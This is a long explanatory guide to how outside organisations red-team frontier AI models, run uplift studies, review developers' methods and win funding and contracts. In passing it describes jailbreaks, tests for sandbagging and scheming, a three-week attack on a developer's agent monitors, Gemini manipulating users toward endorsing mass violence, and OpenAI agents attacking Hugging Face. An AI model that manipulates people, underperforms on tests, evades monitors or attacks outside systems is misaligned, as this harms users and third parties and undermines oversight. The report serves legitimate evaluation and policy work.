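# How outside firms red-team AI models, run uplift studies and assess the security of model weights

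## What outside red-teaming organisations do and who they are

Companies that train large AI models (developers) bring in outside organisations (assessors) to test them, most often in the weeks before a release. Assessors try to get past a model's protections, measure how much it could help someone do dangerous work, and in some cases check whether a thief could copy it. Some assessors are businesses that charge the developer a fee, some are nonprofits, and a few governments run institutes that do similar work. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that lobbies for independent checks on AI, counts a few dozen organisations worldwide.

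### The basic terms

Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, with the owner's permission. For example, a jeweller might pay a retired burglar to try to break into the shop.

Red-teamers who test AI models usually target the safeguards, which are the refusals, filters, monitors and account controls that should stop people misusing the model. A jailbreak is an input or method that makes a model give help its safeguards should block, much as a forged prescription gets drugs from a pharmacist. A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests, as if one forged prescription worked for every drug in the pharmacy.

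A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or removed. Assessors often use a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. The result also depends on elicitation, the effort the assessor puts into drawing out the model's best performance. A low score after weak elicitation means very little, because the model may be able to do more than the test showed.

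Uplift is how much better people perform a task with the model than with only the tools they would otherwise have. Suppose ten people assemble a wardrobe using the printed leaflet and an internet connection, and ten more also have a chatbot. The uplift is the difference in how well the two groups do. A model can answer questions about wardrobes well and still provide no uplift if the leaflet is already good enough.

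Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who copies them can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards, so even very good safeguards offer little protection if the weights are easy to steal.

### From ARC Evals to the present

Beth Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI, left the company in 2022 and formed ARC Evals, the evaluation arm of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, according to Wikipedia. OpenAI gave her team access to several versions of GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023. But the team could not fine-tune the model (train it further on data of their own choosing), and they never had the version that OpenAI released, which handled longer texts and solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged both limits in GPT-4's system card, a document that reports the model's tests and risks.

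Some people nevertheless mistook the exercise for an audit. ARC Evals, by then renamed METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), tried to correct them, writing that its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude amounted to "informal pilots of what an audit might involve". A nondisclosure agreement covered all of the work, METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally committed to letting the findings influence a release.

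Members of the public did the red-teaming at DEF CON 31, the 2023 edition of a large hacker convention in Las Vegas. Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers, describes the event in *Our History & Milestones* as the largest red-teaming exercise on generative AI ever held. The field still includes both small expert teams with privileged access and large crowds with very little access. ARC Evals left its parent organisation at the end of 2023 to become a standalone nonprofit.

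By 2025 outside testing was routine for the largest releases. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged external tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, the planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. Debate then turned to whether such testing should be voluntary. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that presses for external audits and works on standards for them (Fortune, 2026). In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Late that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document that included a pledge, not backed by regulation, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

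### Who does the testing

An assessor's legal form determines who owns it and who profits from its work. Among the nonprofits:

- METR measures what AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, are able to do. More recently it has also studied whether agents might act in ways nobody intended, and whether anyone would notice. It runs on donations and, as METR states, has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses free model access from them.
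- SecureBio works on biological risk. OpenAI uses its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems.
- Transluce does research on AI systems and how to examine them. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the assessors' industry group.
- Redwood Research concentrates on the danger of people losing control of AI systems.
- FAR.AI, based in California, red-teams developers' safeguards alongside its own research on how models fail.
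- Humane Intelligence's nonprofit arm runs red-teaming events, which Humane Intelligence offers as a paid service, and "bias bounties", sets of challenges in which researchers and affected communities look for a system's faults.

The companies differ a good deal in what they sell:

- Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, specialises in cybersecurity and tests how well models can attack computer systems.
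- Gray Swan runs public contests in attacking AI models and sells automated and expert red teaming.
- Haize Labs, a New York start-up, builds software that searches for jailbreaks automatically.
- HackerOne runs bug bounties, programmes that pay independent hackers for each genuine flaw they report. Developers have used it to collect jailbreaks.
- Faculty is a British AI company, now under Accenture, with a record of government work.
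- Apollo Research tests for scheming, meaning a model covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.
- Humane Intelligence also exists as a company, separate from the nonprofit of the same name.

Apollo Research, formerly a nonprofit, became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. Directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its evaluations was growing and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale. It raised money from venture investors and set up a product team, which is building software to monitor AI agents. To protect its mission, it reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The change also gives Apollo a commercial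 interest it didn't have as a nonprofit. Its product team gives priority to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, so Apollo could end up selling monitoring tools to developers whose models its researchers evaluate.

Humane Intelligence split into two organisations in 2025. Its co-founder Rumman Chowdhury stepped down as chief executive of the nonprofit and formed a public benefit corporation with the same name, and Mala Kumar took over the nonprofit. Anyone commissioning work from "Humane Intelligence" should check which one will sign the contract.

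The public institutes are a third group. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Both test models by agreement with developers, and both answer to a government instead of a client. The groups are not fully separate, since METR counts the UK institute among its funders and partners.

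### The services

Assessors use overlapping names for their services, and "red teaming" is used loosely for nearly all of them. The services are easier to tell apart by the question each one answers.

| Question to answer | Service | Access needed | Product delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do if nothing holds it back? | Capability evaluation | A near-final model, often with safeguards reduced or in a helpful-only version | Scores on set tasks, with comparisons to human experts or earlier models |
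| Can an attacker get past the safeguards? | Safeguard red teaming | The model with its real safeguards running, the developer's content rules, a list of known weaknesses | Successful jailbreaks with transcripts, severity ratings, attack success rates |
| Would a specialist find the model's help useful in practice? | Expert probing | A helpful-only model, for specialists to question | Survey scores and written judgements |
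| Does the developer's own testing support its conclusion? | Methodology review | Draft reports, test designs, transcripts, time with staff | Recommendations, ideally with the developer's reply to each |
| How much better do people do with the model? | Uplift study | The model for one group of participants, ordinary tools for another | A measured difference between the groups, with its uncertainty |
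| Could someone steal the weights? | Weight-security assessment | Security documents, system settings, staff interviews, sometimes permission to attack | A list of weaknesses, or a rating on a scale such as RAND's SL1 to SL5 |
| What went wrong, and why? | Incident investigation | Logs, transcripts, staff, the model involved | A reconstruction of events and causes |
| Do the developer's safety claims hold during development? | Embedded assessment | Continuing access to internal systems, records and staff | Reports on specific claims |

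An attack success rate is the share of attacks that get past the safeguards under stated conditions. RAND, an American research institute, defines each of its five security levels by the attackers that a developer's protections should withstand.

The access column matters because the type of access limits what an assessor can learn. A helpful-only model has had its refusals trained away, so testing it reveals nothing about safeguards. If an assessor tests only the public product, the model may refuse, and the assessor won't find out whether it could have answered. OpenAI therefore had cybersecurity and biology assessors test GPT-5 both with and without its mitigations. It also let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test.

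OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes three of the services: independent evaluation, methodology review and expert probing. In an independent evaluation, the assessor uses its own methods to reach its own conclusion about a capability, as METR does when it measures the length of tasks a model can complete. In a methodology review, the assessor examines how the developer ran its tests and what it concluded from them.

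In expert probing, specialists use the model and report their judgements. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited subject experts to take a helpful-only model through biological scenarios they devised and score how much it would help someone like themselves, compared with a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards. It also differs from an uplift study, which has novices attempt the task and measures how they do. An expert who says that a novice would benefit is making a prediction, and experts may be poor judges of where beginners get stuck. Expert probing is much quicker, which is a fair reason to use it when a release is weeks away, but its findings deserve less weight than those of an uplift study.

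The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, groups outside assessments by what they do for the developer. Outsiders may confirm the developer's work, test the same claims by different methods, or supply expertise and extra staff. The Forum's definition of confirmation includes replication, in which assessors rerun the developer's tests to see whether they get the same results. Replication requires a near-identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and developers often can't or won't share all of these.

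Incident investigation is the newest regular part of these organisations' work. In the summer of 2026, METR investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but went back twice because the first set of data had gaps. Investigators need to be able to return because they can't list in advance all the records they will need.

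### A methodology review in practice: gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot recall them or repair the model's safeguards. Attackers can also retrain the model, so measuring how often the released version refuses harmful requests would have missed most of the danger.

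OpenAI's researchers attacked the model themselves before the release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training it first to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The retrained model scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on all but one of the internal biology tests. OpenAI had already placed o3 below "High", which its rules define for biology as the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats.

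Very few outsiders could have repeated this work, which depended on OpenAI's own training software and a great deal of computing power. OpenAI concluded that assessors would contribute more by criticising the method, and it recruited METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to do so. They received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results from a trial of the same method on another model, o4-mini. They also had a one-hour question session with the researchers. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned better elicitation or additional tests, bore on catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

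METR (2025) submitted 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several dealt with ProtocolQA, a test of finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three of the four biology tests, so the judgement that a model was below High seemed to depend largely on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test overstated performance, so OpenAI moved to a corrected version and reran all the models on it. OpenAI also added training data on errors in protocols, which strengthened the simulated attacker's attempt at the skill the test measures.

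The reviewers made 22 recommendations in total. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 labelled urgent. METR reports that OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight.

The one urgent item that METR considers only partly addressed matters more than the count. METR had asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it judges the evidence as a whole, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, which it did not disclose. The model card gives expert scores for individual tests, but METR found no published rule for which of them a model would have to beat. The review supports the claim that OpenAI seriously tried to draw out dangerous capabilities. It gives much less support to the claim that the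 result fell below the threshold for High, because METR did not know what that threshold was.

METR also did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights, and it did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication and asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one, saying that drafts are confidential. METR made the edit and says its conclusions did not change.

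SecureBio also tested the retrained version of the same model on biology tasks. It found the model generally stronger than DeepSeek R1-0528, the leading open-weight model when that work began, and weaker than o3. Readers can easily confuse this work with METR's because one model card thanks both organisations, but SecureBio's scores are evidence about the model, while METR's recommendations are evidence about OpenAI's method.

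### Why developers hire outsiders, and what outsiders usually cannot do

Large developers have their own red teams, with better access than any outsider gets. They still hire outside assessors, partly because people who design a safeguard tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. OpenAI describes outside testing as a protection against "self-confirmation". An assessor with different methods may find a failure that the internal team never looked for, and a finding is more credible when both teams reach it using different methods.

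AI companies also lack some of the knowledge that testing requires. Few employ many virologists, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that in classified fields a developer may not have the data needed to write a proper test. Government institutes have an advantage here.

An outside firm can also recruit more, and more varied, people to think up attacks than a developer could easily employ. Gray Swan's sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, advertises more than 15,000 red teamers on its contest platform, and the company picks teams for private work from the best performers. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, it uses the crowd's discoveries to train Shade, software that continuously attacks clients' models. One contestant, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, had entered more than 1,000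 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000. The prize money has since risen, and Nusca (2026), in *Gray Swan revamps red-teaming contest for AI agents*, reports $300,000 on offer for fooling an AI agent.

The last reason developers use outside assessors is credibility, and it deserves the most suspicion. Gray Swan promises developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Wanting a citation is fine, but a developer that mainly wants one has less reason to give the assessor time and deep access than a developer that wants to learn about its failures. Outsiders may not be able to tell the two apart.

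Outside assessors rarely get to retrain the model. They could not retrain GPT-4 in 2023, and for the same reason they reviewed OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss instead of running their own. Without that access, an assessor can show that a dangerous capability exists but has a weaker basis for saying that one is absent.

Outside testers usually see the model late and briefly. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its 2026 release, and that SecureBio says it got four and had to narrow its assessment. A longer test at that stage would not catch every problem. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to place its own evaluators inside developers, but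 its point about timing still holds.

An assessor also cannot stop a release. In September 2026 no law required developers to hire outside evaluators, NPR reported, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. The developer chooses the assessor, agrees the terms, and decides what to do about the findings.

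## How firms win the work and who pays for it

Developers choose their own assessors, so an engagement usually begins with a private invitation. Assessors can also seek work by running an unpaid pilot, bidding for a government contract, selling through a reseller, or proving their skill in an open competition. Their realistic options depend on how they are funded. METR could test models for years without charging because donors covered its costs, whereas Irregular and Gray Swan are businesses and need paying clients.

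### Invitations from developers

A developer worried about a particular danger looks for an assessor that already knows how to test for it. An assessor can show this expertise by publishing a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. SecureBio, for example, wrote the virology test that OpenAI uses, and has also assessed gpt-oss and GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI.

Published work doesn't always lead to a contract with the developer concerned. FAR.AI built a test called the Attempt to Persuade Eval and tried it on Google's Gemini. According to Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence even though it refused the same request when asked directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests in-house and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. FAR.AI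 is now developing manipulation tests for a public customer, the European AI Office, which is the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models.

OpenAI says it offers every outside assessor compensation and never makes payment depend on the results. Some assessors decline the compensation. According to CNBC, METR took no payment when OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

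Anthropic said it would directly fund Faculty's work inside the company because the work was important and urgent. It also acknowledged that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and said the money should eventually come from governments or pooled funds. A pooled fund takes money from several contributors, so the assessor doesn't depend on a single client. CNBC gives no figure for Accenture's fee.

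An assessor that relies on companies' invitations can also lose them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, points out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, so assessors "have to stay on their good side". This applies even to assessors that charge nothing, because they still need access to the models.

### From unpaid pilot to regular work

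METR's early pilots with developers were unpaid. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had supported its research with compute credits (free use of computing power).

The work has since become regular, as the list of publications in METR's *Updates* shows. In October 2025 METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. It reviewed the next such report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. It then reviewed one section of Anthropic's broader risk report from February 2026 and two sections of the August one. METR also tests some models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

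One engagement can also serve as a model for the next client. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new weaknesses. METR published an account in March 2026. Later that year, OpenAI had a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spend three weeks on the same kind of exercise, testing its own monitoring.

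METR has also used pilots to propose larger projects. Early in 2026 it assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR's *June 2026 progress report* argues that an assessor could repeat this kind of company-wide assessment periodically, and that this looks more promising for risks from misaligned AI than examining a single model at release. By October Anthropic had given six METR researchers nearly the same access to its internal systems as its employees have, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

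METR took more than three years to get from the GPT-4 pilot to that point. A small company with salaries to pay could offer a developer one free pilot as marketing, but could hardly repeat the whole process.

### How METR pays for its work

METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for risk assessments. In its *Featured Research*, this category includes capability evaluations of new models and reviews of developers' own risk reports.

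Its first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND to develop and deploy evaluations for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in the previous six months. Its contributions for all of 2024 totalled $13.6 million, according to the tax filing that CNBC cites. Donors may pay a commitment over several years, so the two figures are not quite comparable, but METR is clearly much richer than it was.

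METR's donors include the UK's AI Security Institute, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of people losing control of AI.

METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, though it used to be open to such gifts within limits. It does accept free tokens, the small units of text by which developers measure and bill the use of a model, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and calls them "significant" without giving their value. Testing an agent on long tasks can use a great many tokens, so METR depends on AI companies for one of its main resources.

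METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and has to compete with AI developers' pay for the people it wants to hire.

### Public tenders

The European AI Office ran the most substantial public tender for this kind of work with published values. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots, meaning separate contracts for which organisations can bid individually. The total came to €9.08 million when the Commission first announced it, as reported in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A copy of the July 2025 notice on a Romanian tender site, licitatia.ro's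 *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), has a slightly higher estimate of €9.33 million. A procurement adviser broke down the original sum in a forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*:

| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million |
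| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as bias and threats to free speech | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

Contractors on the first five lots have similar duties. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how each kind of harm could happen and what level of risk should cause concern. They adapt public tests and build new ones that stay private to the Commission, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the questions. They also write a standard procedure and template for reporting results, and brief officials on new developments. The AI Office can order red teaming and uplift studies as it needs them, so contractors have to be ready for work they can't schedule.

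The results may have legal consequences. The AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate models itself and the Commission to ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. An assessor working for a developer can only recommend such measures.

The adviser, whose company helps organisations bid, also gives rules of thumb for bidders in the post. These are the adviser's own estimates, not the Commission's award criteria. An organisation with fewer than 15 people needs a partner, one with 15 to 50 might manage alone, and one with more than 50 people and over three years of history can bid by itself. Every bidder needs at least one substantial earlier project to cite. The adviser complained that AI tenders keep going to the same general consultancies, which know more about tender paperwork than about AI.

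FAR.AI leads the consortium that won Lot 1, with SecureBio and SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI governance and risk modelling. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists three subcontractors: GovAI for expertise on how attacks might unfold, Nemesys Insights for expertise on CBRN threats, and EquiStamp for help building the tests. FAR.AI is also a red-teaming subcontractor on Lot 4. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work* (2026) reports that the AI Office chose the firm, a policy consultancy, for the sociotechnical work.

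Six organisations is a lot for a contract of this size. FAR.AI expects the work to last three years, so if the value of Lot 1 stayed at €1.8 million, the contract pays €600,000 a year, or €100,000 for each organisation if they share it equally. It may be worth more to them as a credential when they bid for other contracts. SecureBio (2026) describes it as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI in the United States.

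Donors are also subsidising the European work. Founders Pledge lists a $500,000 grant for the evaluations that FAR.AI is developing for the manipulation consortium, which is large compared with the €1.2 million for the whole of Lot 4. Founders Pledge says that the AI Office has a mandate to enforce the rules but lacks the capacity, and that the nonprofits helping it need money before the enforcement deadline. An assessor should therefore work out its full costs before bidding for such a contract, because the contract may not cover them.

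Governments sometimes award a contract without a competition. SaferAI signed one in October 2025 worth £63,542.92, excluding VAT, according to a notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site. SaferAI submitted the only bid, and the official justification was an absence of competition for technical reasons. Buyers can use this route when they believe only one supplier can do the work, so being known to officials is as useful to a small specialist as being known to developers.

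The Pentagon used a faster process for its own bias bounties, which offered the public cash rewards for finding bias. Its Chief Digital and AI Office asked companies for short "discovery papers". Companies whose papers passed then pitched to contracting officers, who could make one award, several or none, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looking for contractors to set up AI ‘bias bounty’ programs*. The officers used "other transaction authority", which lets the department sign agreements for pilot projects outside the usual federal contracting rules.

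The winner had to adapt the AI system for the contest, publicise it, vet and support the participants, check their submissions and suggest fixes for the problems they found. The Pentagon also wanted the vendor to equip it to run later contests itself, which limits the repeat work a vendor can expect. *DOD Launches 1st AI Bias Bounty to Uncover Risks* (Cooper, 2024) reports that the department chose ConductorAI, Bugcrowd and BiasBounty.AI as its partners and that the first contest ran from 29 January to 27 February 2024. Neither DefenseScoop nor Cooper gives a contract value.

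### Resellers and open competitions

A company that doesn't want to bid for each government contract can sell through a reseller. HackerOne offers its AI red teaming to American public bodies through Carahsoft, a distributor that holds "contract vehicles", which are agreements that let an agency place orders on terms already settled. The agency avoids running a full tender, and HackerOne doesn't have to negotiate the basic terms with every agency.

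HackerOne sells continuous bug bounties, challenges with a fixed end date, tests of whole applications, and "spot checks" of something small, such as a chatbot. It says more than 750 of its active hackers specialise in attacking AI through prompts and similar methods. Its brochure doesn't list prices. Much of the testing the brochure describes is of applications built on a model, such as checking whether a chatbot exposes users' information, so a buyer worried about biological weapons would need to ask what relevant expertise HackerOne can supply.

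Open competitions, such as Gray Swan's contests, let an assessor demonstrate its skill in public. Humane Intelligence has built much of its business on public events. In 2024 it worked with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on a competition to find flaws in office software that uses AI. Anyone in the United States could enter the online round, and those who did well could join an in-person exercise at a conference in Arlington, Virginia. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* reports that Humane Intelligence also asked companies to donate access to their models. The nonprofit was then planning more challenges with government partners and other nonprofits.

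The partnership with NIST gave the event official standing, the companies supplied the models, and members of the public did much of the work. Axios does not say how much NIST paid, if anything. Humane Intelligence's fees for other clients do not appear to be public either.

The NIST exercise took place before the 2025 split, so a buyer impressed by it should ask the nonprofit and the company which of the people who ran it still work for each.

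### Comparing the ways to pay

Most assessors combine several kinds of support. For example, METR receives donations and free tokens and has a government contract, while FAR.AI supplements its government contract with donations.

| Payment model | Who pays | Example | Main difficulty for the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | The developer or another client | Anthropic pays for Faculty's work | It needs the client to come back |
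| API credits (free use of a model) | The developer, in kind | METR's free tokens | They pay no salaries, and the developer can withdraw them |
| Donation | Foundations and individuals | METR's $71 million in commitments | Fundraising takes time and depends on donors' interests |
| Government contract | The public | FAR.AI's consortium on Lot 1 | The budget is fixed and may not cover the work |
| Prize pool | The contest's sponsors, who pay the winners | Gray Swan's contests | Costs besides the prizes need separate funding |

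A prize pool suits work that many people can attempt independently, such as looking for jailbreaks. The sponsor knows the maximum cost in advance, but most contestants go unpaid for most of their effort. Prize money can also buy test materials. In December 2023, METR offered bounties for ideas, detailed specifications and working versions of difficult tasks for AI agents.

Very few prices for red teaming or uplift studies are public. Irregular and Gray Swan do not appear to publish what they charge developers, and buyers will generally have to ask for a quote. Better figures are available for companies that measure how useful models are. LMArena, whose users compare models' answers, sells evaluations to OpenAI, Google, xAI and other clients. LMArena (2026) says sales were running at more than $30 million a year by December 2025, less than four months after the service began. It raised $150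 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Vals AI, which tests how models perform in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and has grown this year from eight employees to about 30, CNBC reports.

These companies do not do red teaming, so their revenue is a poor guide to what a jailbreak engagement should cost, but they show where investors see a market. A developer can use LMArena's results to make its product more attractive, whereas an assessor of dangerous capabilities may give the developer a reason to delay a release.

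Costs are a little easier to find than prices, and they are rising. Larger tests use more computing power, and a good test of a specialised danger can require expensive materials. Axios describes a request to EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that to do this responsibly he would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days, from traders. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

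At those prices, a benchmark with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone had tested a model on it. The European AI Office set aside €2 million for all its work on cyber offence. One AI company dismissed Canal's concern and told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would be much cheaper, but it could mean experimenting on systems whose owners had never agreed to it.

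### Rules that create demand

Few rules require anyone to buy an outside assessment, though several encourage it. The Future of Life Institute explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document meant to help developers comply with the AI Act. The code goes further than the Act recommends, because developers who sign it commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks of harm on a very large scale. It allows exceptions, including for a developer that searched early for a qualified evaluator but failed to appoint one.

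In the United States, most of the proposals involve "independent verification organisations". Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, proposed the idea in June 2025. A government would license these organisations to check whether AI companies meet set safety criteria. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, assessors could come to depend on large developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping" their work. Fathom also helped draft the federal bill that would put the idea into practice, so it is an advocate here.

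California acted first. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic had supported both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them the day Newsom signed them. An assessor who hopes to work in California should find out how to register, but a framework and a registry do not by themselves require developers to hire anyone. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using independent verification organisations.

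Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. One of its main provisions concerns independent verification organisations. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has told one of the sponsors that the company supports that provision, and has written that OpenAI would prefer independent technical assessments to be a federal requirement.

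Until Congress passes a law, the closest thing to a national standard is the voluntary, one-page White House Accord of September 2026. The companies that signed it have not yet decided who will fund the outside evaluators it calls for or how much access to give them.

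## Agreeing the scope, access and publication rights

No law or common standard sets what an outside assessor may see or publish, so the developer and the assessor agree on this in a contract before the work starts. Most of these contracts are private. OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts in November 2025, and reporters and assessors have since described some of the terms in other developers' contracts.

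### The claim and the model

Developers may start with a broad request, such as "test our cyber safeguards". The assessor needs a claim that the test could prove wrong, for example that a skilled attacker with an ordinary account and a week won't find a universal jailbreak for a given list of hacking requests. If the contract contains only the broad request, the two sides can disagree about what the results show. The developer might dismiss a successful jailbreak because it never meant to block that kind of request, or cite a narrow test as evidence that the model is safe in general.

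Developers have reason to prefer a narrow claim because it costs less to test and is less likely to produce a surprise shortly before release. Assessors want the freedom to follow unexpected leads. The contract can fix the main claim and reserve, say, a fifth of the time for open exploration.

The contract should also identify the exact version of the model and the settings of its filters and monitors. If it names only "the new model", the assessor may test one version while the developer releases another, as happened with ARC Evals and GPT-4. The developer may still be changing the model and won't want to freeze it for the assessment, so the assessor can ask for notice of any changes and for the system card to state which version the assessor tested.

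### Access, time and computing power

The word "access" alone is too vague for a contract, because it can mean anything from an ordinary account to the developer's private files.

| Access | What it lets the assessor study | The developer's worry | What the contract should settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user or attacker would meet | Testers may disrupt the service | Whether the developer's monitors may ban the testers' accounts |
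| Helpful-only model | What the model can do without refusals | A stolen login would give someone dangerous help | Who may use it, and from which computers |
| Reasoning traces | Whether the model is deceiving people or underperforming on purpose | Rivals could learn from the traces | Whether the assessor sees the full text or a summary |
| Internal documents | Whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions | Trade secrets may leak | Which documents, and how to ask for more |

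*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, favours giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and expects them to prove that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any. The minimum may be enough for a routine test, but it is poorly suited to investigations. When METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story published by The Indian Express.

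METR has since asked for much more in future investigations, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Reviewers need the right to ask questions even when they are only reviewing documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of an Anthropic risk report. The reviewers drew on answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and a version of the report containing five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. A contract can name who must answer such questions and by when.

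The testing period should start when the assessor's access works. Otherwise a late login or a broken connection shortens the test, and the developer has no obligation to make up the lost days. The same clause should cover computing power, including any limit on how many requests the assessor can send per minute. An attack that would have succeeded on the thousandth attempt looks like a failure if the assessor can make only 500.

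### Data, confidentiality and ownership

Each side holds data that the other wants deleted. An assessor may have spent months writing secret test questions, which lose their value if the developer keeps them and trains a model on them. OpenAI therefore offers some assessors "zero-data retention", under which it doesn't store what they send to the model. The developer doesn't want an assessor to keep transcripts full of dangerous answers. But an assessor that deletes everything when the work ends can't defend its findings if someone disputes them later, so the contract needs to set a deletion date and provide for secure storage until then.

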